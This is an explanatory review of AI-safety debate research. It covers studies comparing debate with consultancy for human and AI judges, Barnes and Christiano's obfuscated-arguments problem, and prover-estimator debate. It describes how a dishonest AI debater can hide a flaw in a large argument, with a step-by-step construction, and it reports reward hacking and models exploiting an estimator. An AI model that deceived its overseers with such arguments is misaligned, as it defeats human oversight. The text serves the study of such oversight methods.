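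The consultancy sessions show how easily a single AI can mislead people. In 140 of them, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49 per cent of those judges still had the right answer at the end. Consultants persuaded more often when they were right. In the 83 sessions where the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75 per cent of judges switched to the right answer. A hospital panel would be in the same position as those 140 judges if it had rightly marked the reply about the tumour as dishonest and then heard only the AI's case for B.

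Rahman and colleagues also looked at which way people changed their minds. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions and 8.6 per cent of debate sessions. Sceptics showed no clear difference. The difference was largest among people who were unsure at first, who gave up about 41 per cent of their right answers after consultancy and 12 per cent after debate.

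Debate had no such advantage in correcting wrong answers. The most confident judges corrected 42 per cent of their wrong answers with consultancy and 33 per cent with debate, though that gap could be chance. Having an opponent mostly helped people keep the right answers they already had.

In the hospital case, if B is an error, the panel's old label was right, and debate only has to stop the AI from talking people out of it. But if A is a refinement, the panel has to give up a label it has already applied, and the evidence that debate helps with this is weaker.

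Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said "50 per cent" would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy. In both conditions judges were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80 per cent sure.

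Rahman and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4o as the judge. After debate, it was right 69.8 per cent of the time, about as often as the human judges. When they gave it a human participant's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, and let the debaters see them too, its accuracy was 78.5 per cent.

### Judges on unfamiliar ground

Each participant in that study judged several claims about one subject, so what they learned in one debate could have affected their judgment in the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this by showing each person a single debate or consultancy. They also chose subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft.

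Each participant was first asked a general question, such as whether humans have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and then a specific one. In this example, the specific question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so restricted an existing market, or funded some research and decided that such flights weren't viable. Somebody who thinks no such aircraft ever flew will lean towards the second answer, which is false. The participant gave an answer and a confidence rating, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

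The study used 507 responses across five conditions. The table gives the percentage of people's answers that were right in the main conditions, with p-values that Carro and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| Condition | Before | After | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |
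| Majority vote of three judges after debate | 43.1 | 62.5 | 0.028 |
| Vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | 0.028 |

Of the 92 people who saw a debate and then answered the same question again, 38 started out right and 54 wrong. Debate led 19 people to correct themselves and 4 to abandon a right answer. Of the 80 people in consultancy, about as many corrected themselves (16) as abandoned a right answer (18).

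The debate group's gain somewhat overstates the effect of debate, because the group happened to start with more wrong answers than right ones, so even random changes of mind would have helped. If the 23 people who switched had been a random selection from the group, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 away from it, for a net gain of 4 people. The actual net gain was 15, and the debate is the obvious explanation for most of it. The advantage over consultancy is less certain. With groups of this size, chance could account for the gap between the final figures of 57.6 and 48.8 per cent.

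People's general beliefs still strongly influenced their answers after the debate. Among the 45 people in the debate group who held the false general belief, the number with the right specific answer rose from 9 to 20. That is a large improvement, though not statistically significant on its own, and the other 25 were wrong even after reading a direct refutation of their belief.

Consultancy also raised people's average confidence, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too. A hospital that took its panel's growing confidence as a sign of endorsement would therefore rate consultancy, the worse procedure, above debate.

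### Does a correction carry over to other questions?

In one condition, Carro and colleagues asked judges a question after the debate that the debaters had not argued about. For example, a judge who had read about American aviation policy might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge who had really changed her mind about supersonic aircraft should also do better on this question.

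Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before and 58.4 per cent after, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit transfers. This is weak evidence, since the adjusted p-value is 1.0 and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final figure, 49 to 67 per cent, includes chance. They also note that people did about as well on the new question as others did on the original one. But the interval for that comparison runs from 13 points worse on the new question to 15 points better, which is too wide to show that the two are equal. People who held the true general belief did slightly worse on the new question.

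This is unfortunate, because overseers would need transfer more than anything else from a debate about values. A value distinction is a rule for future cases. If the panel rejects B after hearing about the nurse and the blood thinner, the hospital needs the panel to recognise the same fault in a reply about a transplant list.

### Panels and votes

The highest accuracy for people in the table comes from combining three judges. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted, without running a separate experiment. Weighting the votes by confidence raised both the starting and final figures by about three points, so the gain was about the same.

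Voting depends on judges' errors cancelling out, and errors that come from a shared belief don't. After debate, the majority was right 83 per cent of the time in the 36 groups where most members held the true general belief, and 42 per cent of the time in the 36 where most held the false one. A panel of only doctors and nurses could easily be like the second kind of group if B appeals to people who have to deliver bad news. Adding more clinicians wouldn't help, though adding patients might.

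Group discussion did not improve accuracy as voting did. Another set of participants read the debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after reading (not significant after correction) and was 62 per cent after the discussion, but their confidence rose by another five points.

Results from panels of AI judges were more worrying. Carro and colleagues used instructions to give copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different beliefs, then had them discuss debates in groups of three. Judges in the minority were three times as likely to switch answers as judges in the majority. Minority judges gave up a right answer in 26 per cent of cases and switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 18 per cent, even though those who were right had reported more confidence.

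In panels made up of copies of one AI model, minority judges who were right switched more often than those who were wrong. The paper suggests that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, but the gap could be chance (adjusted p = 0.55), and the finding is about AI judges, not people. In the human groups, discussion moved roughly equal numbers of people in each direction. In panels that mixed different AI models, wrong minority judges switched more often than right ones. The contrast between mixed and uniform panels was significant with seven judges but not with three. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas made the difference.

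### When debate helps a model judge

Carro and colleagues found that debate made some single AI judges more accurate and others less. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small model Gemma 3 fell from 72 to 48 per cent. When the researchers gave the judges a false general belief, debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less accurate but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4 to 20 per cent.

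Some of the small models responded to the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, was right 83 per cent of the time when it read the argument for the true statement first and 42 per cent when it read it second. Such a judge fails the criterion of stability under changes in presentation, whatever its values. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect, so only particular judges have this weakness, and swapping the order of the arguments is an easy way to find it.

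Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information she lacks, and less when she has to revise a belief. The judge models probably knew most of the facts from training, so the debaters had little to tell them. If this explanation is right, debate is likely to help less with value distinctions, because the panel often has the facts already and has to decide whether to change its mind.

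*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for conditions that predict when debate will work, using programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the proposed solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions, so that it gained nothing by approving everything.

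Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, though a simpler prompt cut one of these gains to 7 points. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic. With one pair of models, the judge started summarising the argument instead of testing it, and reviewers found that only 16 to 31 per cent of correct verdicts in debate rested on independent checking, compared with 67 to 82 per cent in consultancy.

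Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones. A hospital would want the same pattern from its own test.

The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals added nothing, which agrees with the finding from the story debates that one turn was as good as two. Rebuttals could still matter in a test of values. The critics in this experiment were free to agree with a solution and seldom invented faults in correct ones, so the proposer had few unfair objections to answer. An opponent rewarded for winning would attack A as hard as it would attack B, so A's defender would need a chance to reply.

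A commenter on the team's later post objected that a critic who may agree isn't an adversary, and that the setup is closer to grading with an assistant than to debate. The team accepted that it isn't adversarial. Their results therefore show that a good critic can help a weaker judge, but they don't test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In June 2026 the team added mathematics problems, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) described the pattern as a threshold of ability below which a judge can't make use of a critic. The weakest judges made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check. The threshold seems to depend on the subject. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did better with debate than with consultancy in mathematics but not in programming, while the smallest judge gained significantly in neither. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* conjectured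 in 2019 that such a threshold exists, and these results are some evidence for it, at least for AI judges. However, they come from only a few pairs of models, and the judge and critic were always from the same family, so the two may have shared blind spots.

The added results also show how much the choice of baseline matters. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.75 when it saw only the proposed solution, 0.68 when it also heard the proposer defend it (consultancy), and 0.75 after a full debate. Debate beat consultancy only because the proposer's defence had made the judge less accurate. The smallest judge did better reading the solution by itself (0.63) than after debate (0.58). A hospital that compared debate only with a one-sided presentation could wrongly conclude that debate had improved its panel's judgment, so it should also test the panel with only the case and the proposed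 rule.

Elasky and colleagues also found that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. They suspect that much of the improvement came from judges copying a better-informed critic, despite instructions to work things out for themselves. Part of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on the hardest problems. Still, judges who copy a reliable critic give accurate verdicts without understanding them, which is enough for marking programs but not for endorsing a view of honesty.

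### How far to trust one verdict

All these experiments measure movement towards an answer the researchers already knew, and they measure it soon after the debate, within minutes in the studies with people. A participant who correctly moved from "false" to "true" on a claim about masks counts as a success whether she understood the evidence, gave in to the better speaker or would have changed her mind back the next morning. This is reasonable because the researchers wanted to know whether she ended up right, and they had an answer key to check against.

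Even by that measure, people in the two large studies were right only 58 to 70 per cent of the time after a debate. Suppose an AI proposes 50 errors and 50 refinements, and a judge correctly identifies 70 per cent of each. She approves 35 refinements and 15 errors, so 30 per cent of the distinctions she approves are errors. If she were right only 58 per cent of the time, that share would be 42 per cent. If the AI mostly proposes errors, say 80 out of 100, the judge who is right 70 per cent of the time approves 24 errors and 14 refinements, so most of the distinctions she approves are errors.

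Those accuracy figures come from questions that researchers chose to be hard for the participants, so a panel might do better on an easy distinction. People can do much better when a quotation can settle the matter, and were right 88 per cent of the time in Khan and colleagues' debates. Keeping only confident verdicts helped a little in Carro and colleagues' debates, where 75 per cent of verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more were right, compared with 61 per cent of all verdicts. Only about a quarter of verdicts were that confident.

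One approval after one debate is therefore weak evidence. Approval from a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time turns even odds into odds of 7 to 3. If three such judges made independent mistakes, a majority of them would be right 78 per cent of the time. But judges who trained in the same profession and read the same transcript will share some mistakes, so a hospital would have to vary both the judges and the debates to get close to 78 per cent.

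## The obfuscated-arguments problem

A debater has to find the flaw in a bad answer before pointing it out. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano studied debates between people about physics and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that an equally able opponent cannot find.

The prime-number example avoided this difficulty because the honest debater could count the primes in each half of the range, so it always knew which half to dispute. A debater that can't tell which half contains the mistake has to guess at every split.

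In 2019, Barnes and colleagues had already noticed that a dishonest debater could exploit their rules by making up a very large, slightly flawed argument. The rules told the judge to treat an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Their fixes for evasion, ambiguity and misleading implications did not solve this problem, and they still had no solution in 2020.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

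Barnes and Christiano define obfuscated arguments by a set of conditions. They also describe honest arguments that look the same to a judge.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong. | The conclusion is right. |
| Fragility | A small number of faulty steps makes the argument invalid. | The argument depends on so many steps at once that a small number of faults could make it invalid. |
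| Size | The argument is so large that no simple search is likely to find a fault. | The argument is so large that a random search could not find a fault if there were one. |
| The objection | The honest debater doesn't know where the faults are and can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. | The dishonest debater claims that there are enough faults to sink the argument, but that it can't tell where they are. |

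The problem arises only if the honest debater also can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This may be because that claim is false, because she doesn't know whether it's true, or because she knows it only by an intuition she can't explain.

Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees that it is complicated and that the two debaters disagree about whether a flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument. Any step she checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is obfuscated.

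### One false claim among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how easily a debater can produce such an argument. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. It then supports F with two claims:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F (if A, then F)

In formal logic, an "if–then" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the first claim is false if A is false, and the second claim is false if A is true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

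For example, F might be "the Moon is made of cheese" and A might be "the coin in this sealed box shows heads". Both debaters know that F is false, but neither has looked in the box. An opponent who has to choose one claim to dispute can only guess.

The dishonest debater then splits both claims again, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. To support A, it asserts

- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

and to support A ⇒ F, it asserts

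- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Both pairs follow the same pattern. To support a claim X, the debater picks an uncertain statement P and asserts P ⇒ X and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both assertions are true, because an if–then claim is true whenever its second part is true. If X is false, exactly one assertion is false. It is P ⇒ X if P is true, and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X if P is false.

A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false claim. After *d* rounds, a false claim has been split into 2<sup>*d*</sup> claims, exactly one of which is false. To the debaters, each claim is equally likely to be the false one.

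Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims. If a judge checks 20 of them at random, she has about a 2 per cent chance of finding the false one. In a debate that follows a single branch, the dishonest debater writes only ten pairs of claims rather than all 1,024, and its opponent has to guess correctly ten times in a row to reach the false one.

Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the argument contains such a flaw. She checks 20 claims and finds them all true. If there is a flaw, the probability of this result is 1,004/1,024, or about 0.98. If there is none, the probability is 1. By Bayes' rule,

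$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{20 clean checks}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.495.$$

The 20 checks have reduced her suspicion from 50 per cent to 49.5 per cent. To reduce it to 10 per cent, she would have to check about 910 of the 1,024 claims. If the debater split the claims for ten more rounds, she would find the false claim with 20 checks about once in 52,000 attempts.

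Random checks work much better on an argument that can only fail if many of its steps are wrong. If at least a tenth of the 1,024 claims had to be false for the conclusion to be false, 20 checks would find a false one about 88 per cent of the time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an AI that claims most of the papers in a field support some assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and the AI says that 66 support it. If there is no majority, the AI must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the error. If the AI says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and the opponent has to check all 50.

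Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

### The factors of RSA-2048

A judge could easily dismiss the argument about the coin, since a coin has nothing to do with the Moon. In another example from Barnes and Christiano, the claims do bear on the conclusion. The debaters argue about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, has any prime factors.

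The honest debater uses a primality test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. She supports the result with a proof that the test is reliable. In the proof, she claims that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always correct when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X and none greater than X. (The example works better if both claims cover only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, because exactly one of its two prime factors is in that range.) The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but not which. If she could always tell, she could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times, but nobody knows a practical way to factor RSA-2048.

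However, the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying it knows one of the steps is wrong but can't tell which. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a formal treatment from 2024, extends the example to many intervals. The dishonest debater claims that none of them contains a factor, and its opponent has to check every one.

Barnes and Christiano thought this example would not cause trouble in practice because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Her opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that there isn't one, while her own failure to find a factor would be very weak evidence that none exists. Barnes also told Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the proof would not be very long. Judges could learn to distrust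 arguments that rely on well-known hard computations. But mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so an argument can contain a hidden error without looking strange.

### The physics arguments

The team could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions it was studying. Barnes and Christiano published three of these arguments as trees of questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each question in a tree has an honest answer and a dishonest one, and the dishonest answers to the smaller questions below it are supposed to imply its dishonest answer. In the first tree, for instance, answering "yes" to two smaller questions should imply that the answer to the main question is "It speeds up".

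Such an argument fails if a dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest one, or if the smaller answers don't imply the larger one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the failure except by checking every question. At the early splits, they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it. One reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball example had spread her doubt evenly over the parts, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

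People can learn to build obfuscated arguments. The debater picks a claim related to the answer it has to defend, one that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim also has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats this for the new claims. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support the false answer easily.

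For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest arguments as trees, and these arguments were also long and fragile. The trees had around 30 questions with less than half of the argument drawn. The debaters' largest disagreement at the end of a branch was between answers of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74 per cent sure that all of them are right.

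An honest debater can also lose because of poor preparation. In an argument about three icebergs, Barnes and Christiano expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one question, because whoever built the argument tree hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages could support her answer. She would have had to reorganise that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

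A judge can't reliably recognise an obfuscated argument by whether it reflects how the debater reached its belief, because an honest debater's argument may not reflect this either. An expert may reach an answer through a shortcut that she trusts from experience, and then have to justify the shortcut to the judge or give a much longer argument without it.

The same tactic appeared in debates without a fixed format. How much it helped dishonest debaters there was less clear, since they could already win by being evasive or deliberately misreading their opponents.

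### Rules for flaws that nobody can find

If a debater must point to the flaw or concede, a dishonest debater with an obfuscated argument wins, because its opponent can't locate the flaw. Letting a debater win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere would help against obfuscated arguments, but a dishonest debater could say the same about any long honest argument.

If debaters can obfuscate arguments about values too, a hospital using the first rule would approve some conceptual errors, and one using the second would reject refinements that need a long defence. Training would probably make both problems worse, since debaters would learn to use whichever tactic the rule rewards.

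The judge could also decline to give a verdict. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a design in which a debate can end undecided if neither side presents a complete and convincing argument. The judge then doesn't have to accept a bad argument by default, but she also can't accept a good answer whose only justification is too long to check. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because a method that usually ended in a draw would be unusable.

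The earlier fixes don't help either. An honest debater can give up points to choose the next topic, but if it doesn't know where the mistake is, it can only guess which topic to choose. Cross-examination exposes inconsistency, but a dishonest debater can be consistent without knowing which of its claims is false.

### What happens to the complexity result

Cross-examination extended the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger, but the proof still assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real AIs might know shortcuts through arguments that would be impossibly long for humans, and that debaters could spell out only the parts they disagreed about.

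*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyses this hope by counting steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't judge directly, and that justifying each step in a form they can judge would take another 1,000. The full argument in that form would have a million steps. In a debate, the AI would write out its own 1,000 steps, its opponent would dispute one, and the AI would expand only that one, for a total of 2,000.

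Obfuscation can eliminate this saving. The first AI can include steps that neither AI knows how to evaluate, and assert an answer to each. If one answer is wrong, the opponent doesn't know which step to dispute, and in the worst case must have every step expanded.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, overseers can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA, short for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but can't be trusted, writes down a complete proof. Arthur must check it in polynomial time, possibly using random choices, and reach the right verdict with high probability. So the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument, and somebody must be able to check it with a reasonable amount of computation.

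Theorists generally believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it. Debate might still help people check arguments too long for them to read, but those arguments would have to be short compared with the computation used to train the AI. An elaborate debate would add little if there were enough computing power to check every step, because the debaters could write out their proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human judge look for flaws.

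### Knowledge learned from many examples

Barnes and Christiano explain the problem by distinguishing between reasoning step by step, as in logic or arithmetic, and learning from many examples, as a doctor learns to recognise a rash. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning, but an expert may be justifiably 90 per cent confident of something because of patterns she has learned. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts could seldom justify such confidence by writing out, in a reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson could check.

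Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater has found that it solves a certain sort of problem more reliably by thinking about energy, while the other claims to do better by thinking about forces. Neither has a logical argument for its method. In principle, they could debate the evidence instead. One would claim that its method worked well on each half of its training examples, and the other would dispute the claim about one half. In practice, a trained model is unlikely to remember how well a method did on which examples, so the debaters wouldn't know which half to dispute.

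The same difference explains how an AI can easily answer a question and still miss the flaw in another debater's argument about it. The dishonest debater can organise its argument around concepts that the honest one doesn't normally use. Even if the honest debater could find flaws in arguments of a certain form, it might not be able to convince the judge that it could.

Judges have even less to go on. Barnes said that she might notice an argument looked suspicious in a debate about mechanics, because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looked like in a debate about quantum physics.

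Barnes and Christiano therefore looked for another way to supervise learned knowledge. One idea, *imitative generalisation*, is to extract what a model has learned from its data in a form that people can question, possibly with the help of debate. Barnes told Filan that they did not yet have a version that seemed likely to work.

### Objections and replies

One reader of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that she might be unable to justify her suspicion beyond saying that she has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy. An obfuscated argument can therefore succeed as long as the judge doesn't find it odd, even if an expert would.

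Another suggestion was to make both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote a sentence that seems unsupported from the other's text and demand the passage that supports it. Barnes and Christiano accepted that this works and thought it was close to how people would run debates in practice. But it limits debate to arguments short enough to write out, so it doesn't go beyond MA.

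The finding may also be specific to physics, as the reader who proposed the new debate wondered. The choice of questions gives this suspicion some support. Barnes and colleagues took them from the book *Thinking Physics* and deliberately looked for problems without a simple, decisive argument for the right answer. This made honest arguments longer and probably made dishonest ones easier to disguise. However, Barnes and Christiano pointed out that people may not be naturally good at obfuscation, so AIs might use it more effectively.

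A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* questioned how often debaters can build such arguments. A debater has to spread a small chance of error over many claims, which is easy with the factors of a large number but may be difficult in other subjects. The reply was that weaker versions are probably common. For instance, an AI asked for the best solution to a problem can offer the best one it has found so far while knowing that more work would find a better one. In most such cases the opponent can win if it has more time. Factoring is unusual because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is so wide.

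### How little testing followed

The evidence for the 2020 finding was informal. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had written several of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and concluded that a debater could become good at writing them with practice. She said the team had not established this in a way that should necessarily convince other people, though she was pessimistic herself.

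Researchers have nevertheless taken the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats it as the main way a debate could fail to give the answer that a full examination of the argument would give. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes ways to avoid it as an active area of research. Most of this work has been theoretical, including new protocols such as prover-estimator debate, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 trials on a larger scale.

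Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, note that earlier experiments with language models didn't address obfuscation. They trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model to use prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages. The models didn't learn to reason truthfully or robustly. They settled on strategies that either exploited weaknesses in the estimator (the copy that judged how likely each claim was to be true) or conveyed no useful information. This is weak evidence about obfuscation, because a model this small may fail for many other reasons. Even before training, it sometimes failed to produce a valid probability when the rules required one.

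*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports more encouraging results on mathematics problems with known answers. When the researchers trained a single model to get high ratings from an AI judge, its ratings kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, ratings and accuracy both rose. If dishonest debaters had regularly won with obfuscated arguments, accuracy would probably have suffered. But a rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show how often an opponent knew that an answer was wrong and couldn't find the mistake. Mathematics may also be a favourable subject for debate. Barnes and colleagues chose physics partly because they were already fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics.

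A direct test would measure how often opponents find the false step as arguments get longer. Experimenters could withhold a few facts from two equally able debaters and ask one to build a false argument that depends on those facts. The experimenters would know where the error was, but neither debater would. The experimenters would also have to show judges honest arguments of the same length, to see whether the judges could tell the two apart.

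## Debate protocols designed to prevent obfuscation

A debater can hide a flaw among claims that nobody can check, so one remedy is to ban such claims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) did this with a protocol called doubly-efficient debate. Their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a protocol that allows such claims but no longer requires the opponent to find the false one.

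### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a complexity theory term for a source that answers any question in a single step. The AI follows a set of instructions, some of which require human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of reviewing the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Deciding which flaws are clear requires judgement, so the AI predicts what an expert would say about each study.

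The first debater writes out all its work, including these predictions. The second debater points to one step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, consulting a person at most once. A review that relied on 5,000 judgements would therefore need at most one from a person. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task takes, even if its opponent can use far more.

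A debater can't obfuscate in this protocol because the debaters can predict how a person would judge every step, so an honest opponent can read the whole argument and find the mistake. The drawback, again, is the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to making a programmer document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

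The protocol is designed to reward the AIs as unlimited human judgement would. So if the hospital panel would misjudge a step, the debate will reward the AI that predicts the misjudgement.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the *prover* defends an answer and the *estimator* only assigns probabilities. A debate goes as follows.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its probability that the right answer is yes.
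2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account how the subclaims depend on each other. The protocol then uses these probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each subclaim at random.
4. An agreed rule combines the draws into "true" or "false" for the original claim. If this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
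5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the claim.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the protocol compares the estimator's probability with that judgement.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if an answer drawn at random using the estimator's first probability matches the prover's. Later rounds have higher stakes.

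The prover chooses which subclaim to contest and must say whether the estimator's estimate is too high or too low. In older protocols, the prover's opponent chose the subclaim.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. Under the older rules, the opponent would pick the false one only one time in ten.

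In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives the original claim a probability of 0. It gives each of the ten subclaims a 90 per cent chance of being true and specifies that exactly one is false. Every draw then contains one false subclaim, so the combined result is always "false", which matches the estimator's probability for the original claim. The prover therefore gains nothing.

The prover then picks a subclaim for a person to judge and says that 90 per cent was too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. Its average gain is

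$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that 90 per cent was too high. The estimator has therefore avoided being beaten, even though it does not know which subclaim is false.

It did have to say how the subclaims depend on each other. If it had treated them as independent, all ten would have been true in about 35 per cent of draws (0.9 to the tenth power). The prover could then have gained by saying that a probability of 0 for the original claim was too low.

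A prover that could identify the false subclaim could pick it, say that 90 per cent was too high, and gain 0.9. The proof deals with this by letting the estimator use the prover's abilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for any prover there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation than the prover and whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. A dishonest prover then gains almost nothing beyond its starting reward, and it seldom gets that reward because the estimator's first probability seldom matches a wrong answer.

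The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't provide a usable way to build one, because it constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against true answers that nobody has. Developers would have to hope that training finds a good estimator. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so splits have to be small. And because the guarantee holds on average over many questions, a dishonest prover may still win on some of them.

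### Stability

The protocol also has to let an honest prover win. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, but a dishonest estimator gives the original claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90 per cent, as before. The prover can pick any subclaim and say that its probability was too low, but gains only 0.1, although the estimator was completely wrong about the original claim. If each subclaim splits into ten more, the estimator can spread its error again, and after three splits it is off by only 0.001 on each subclaim.

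Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. In the form that their proof uses, a split is ρ-stable if, for any error ε,

$$|p_i - t_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every subclaim } i \quad \text{implies} \quad |P - t| \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the estimator's probability for subclaim *i*, and *t<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. *P* is the probability that the original claim comes out true in the draws, and *t* is 1 or 0 in the same way. (The paper also states stability in terms of errors in each probability given the answers to earlier subclaims.)

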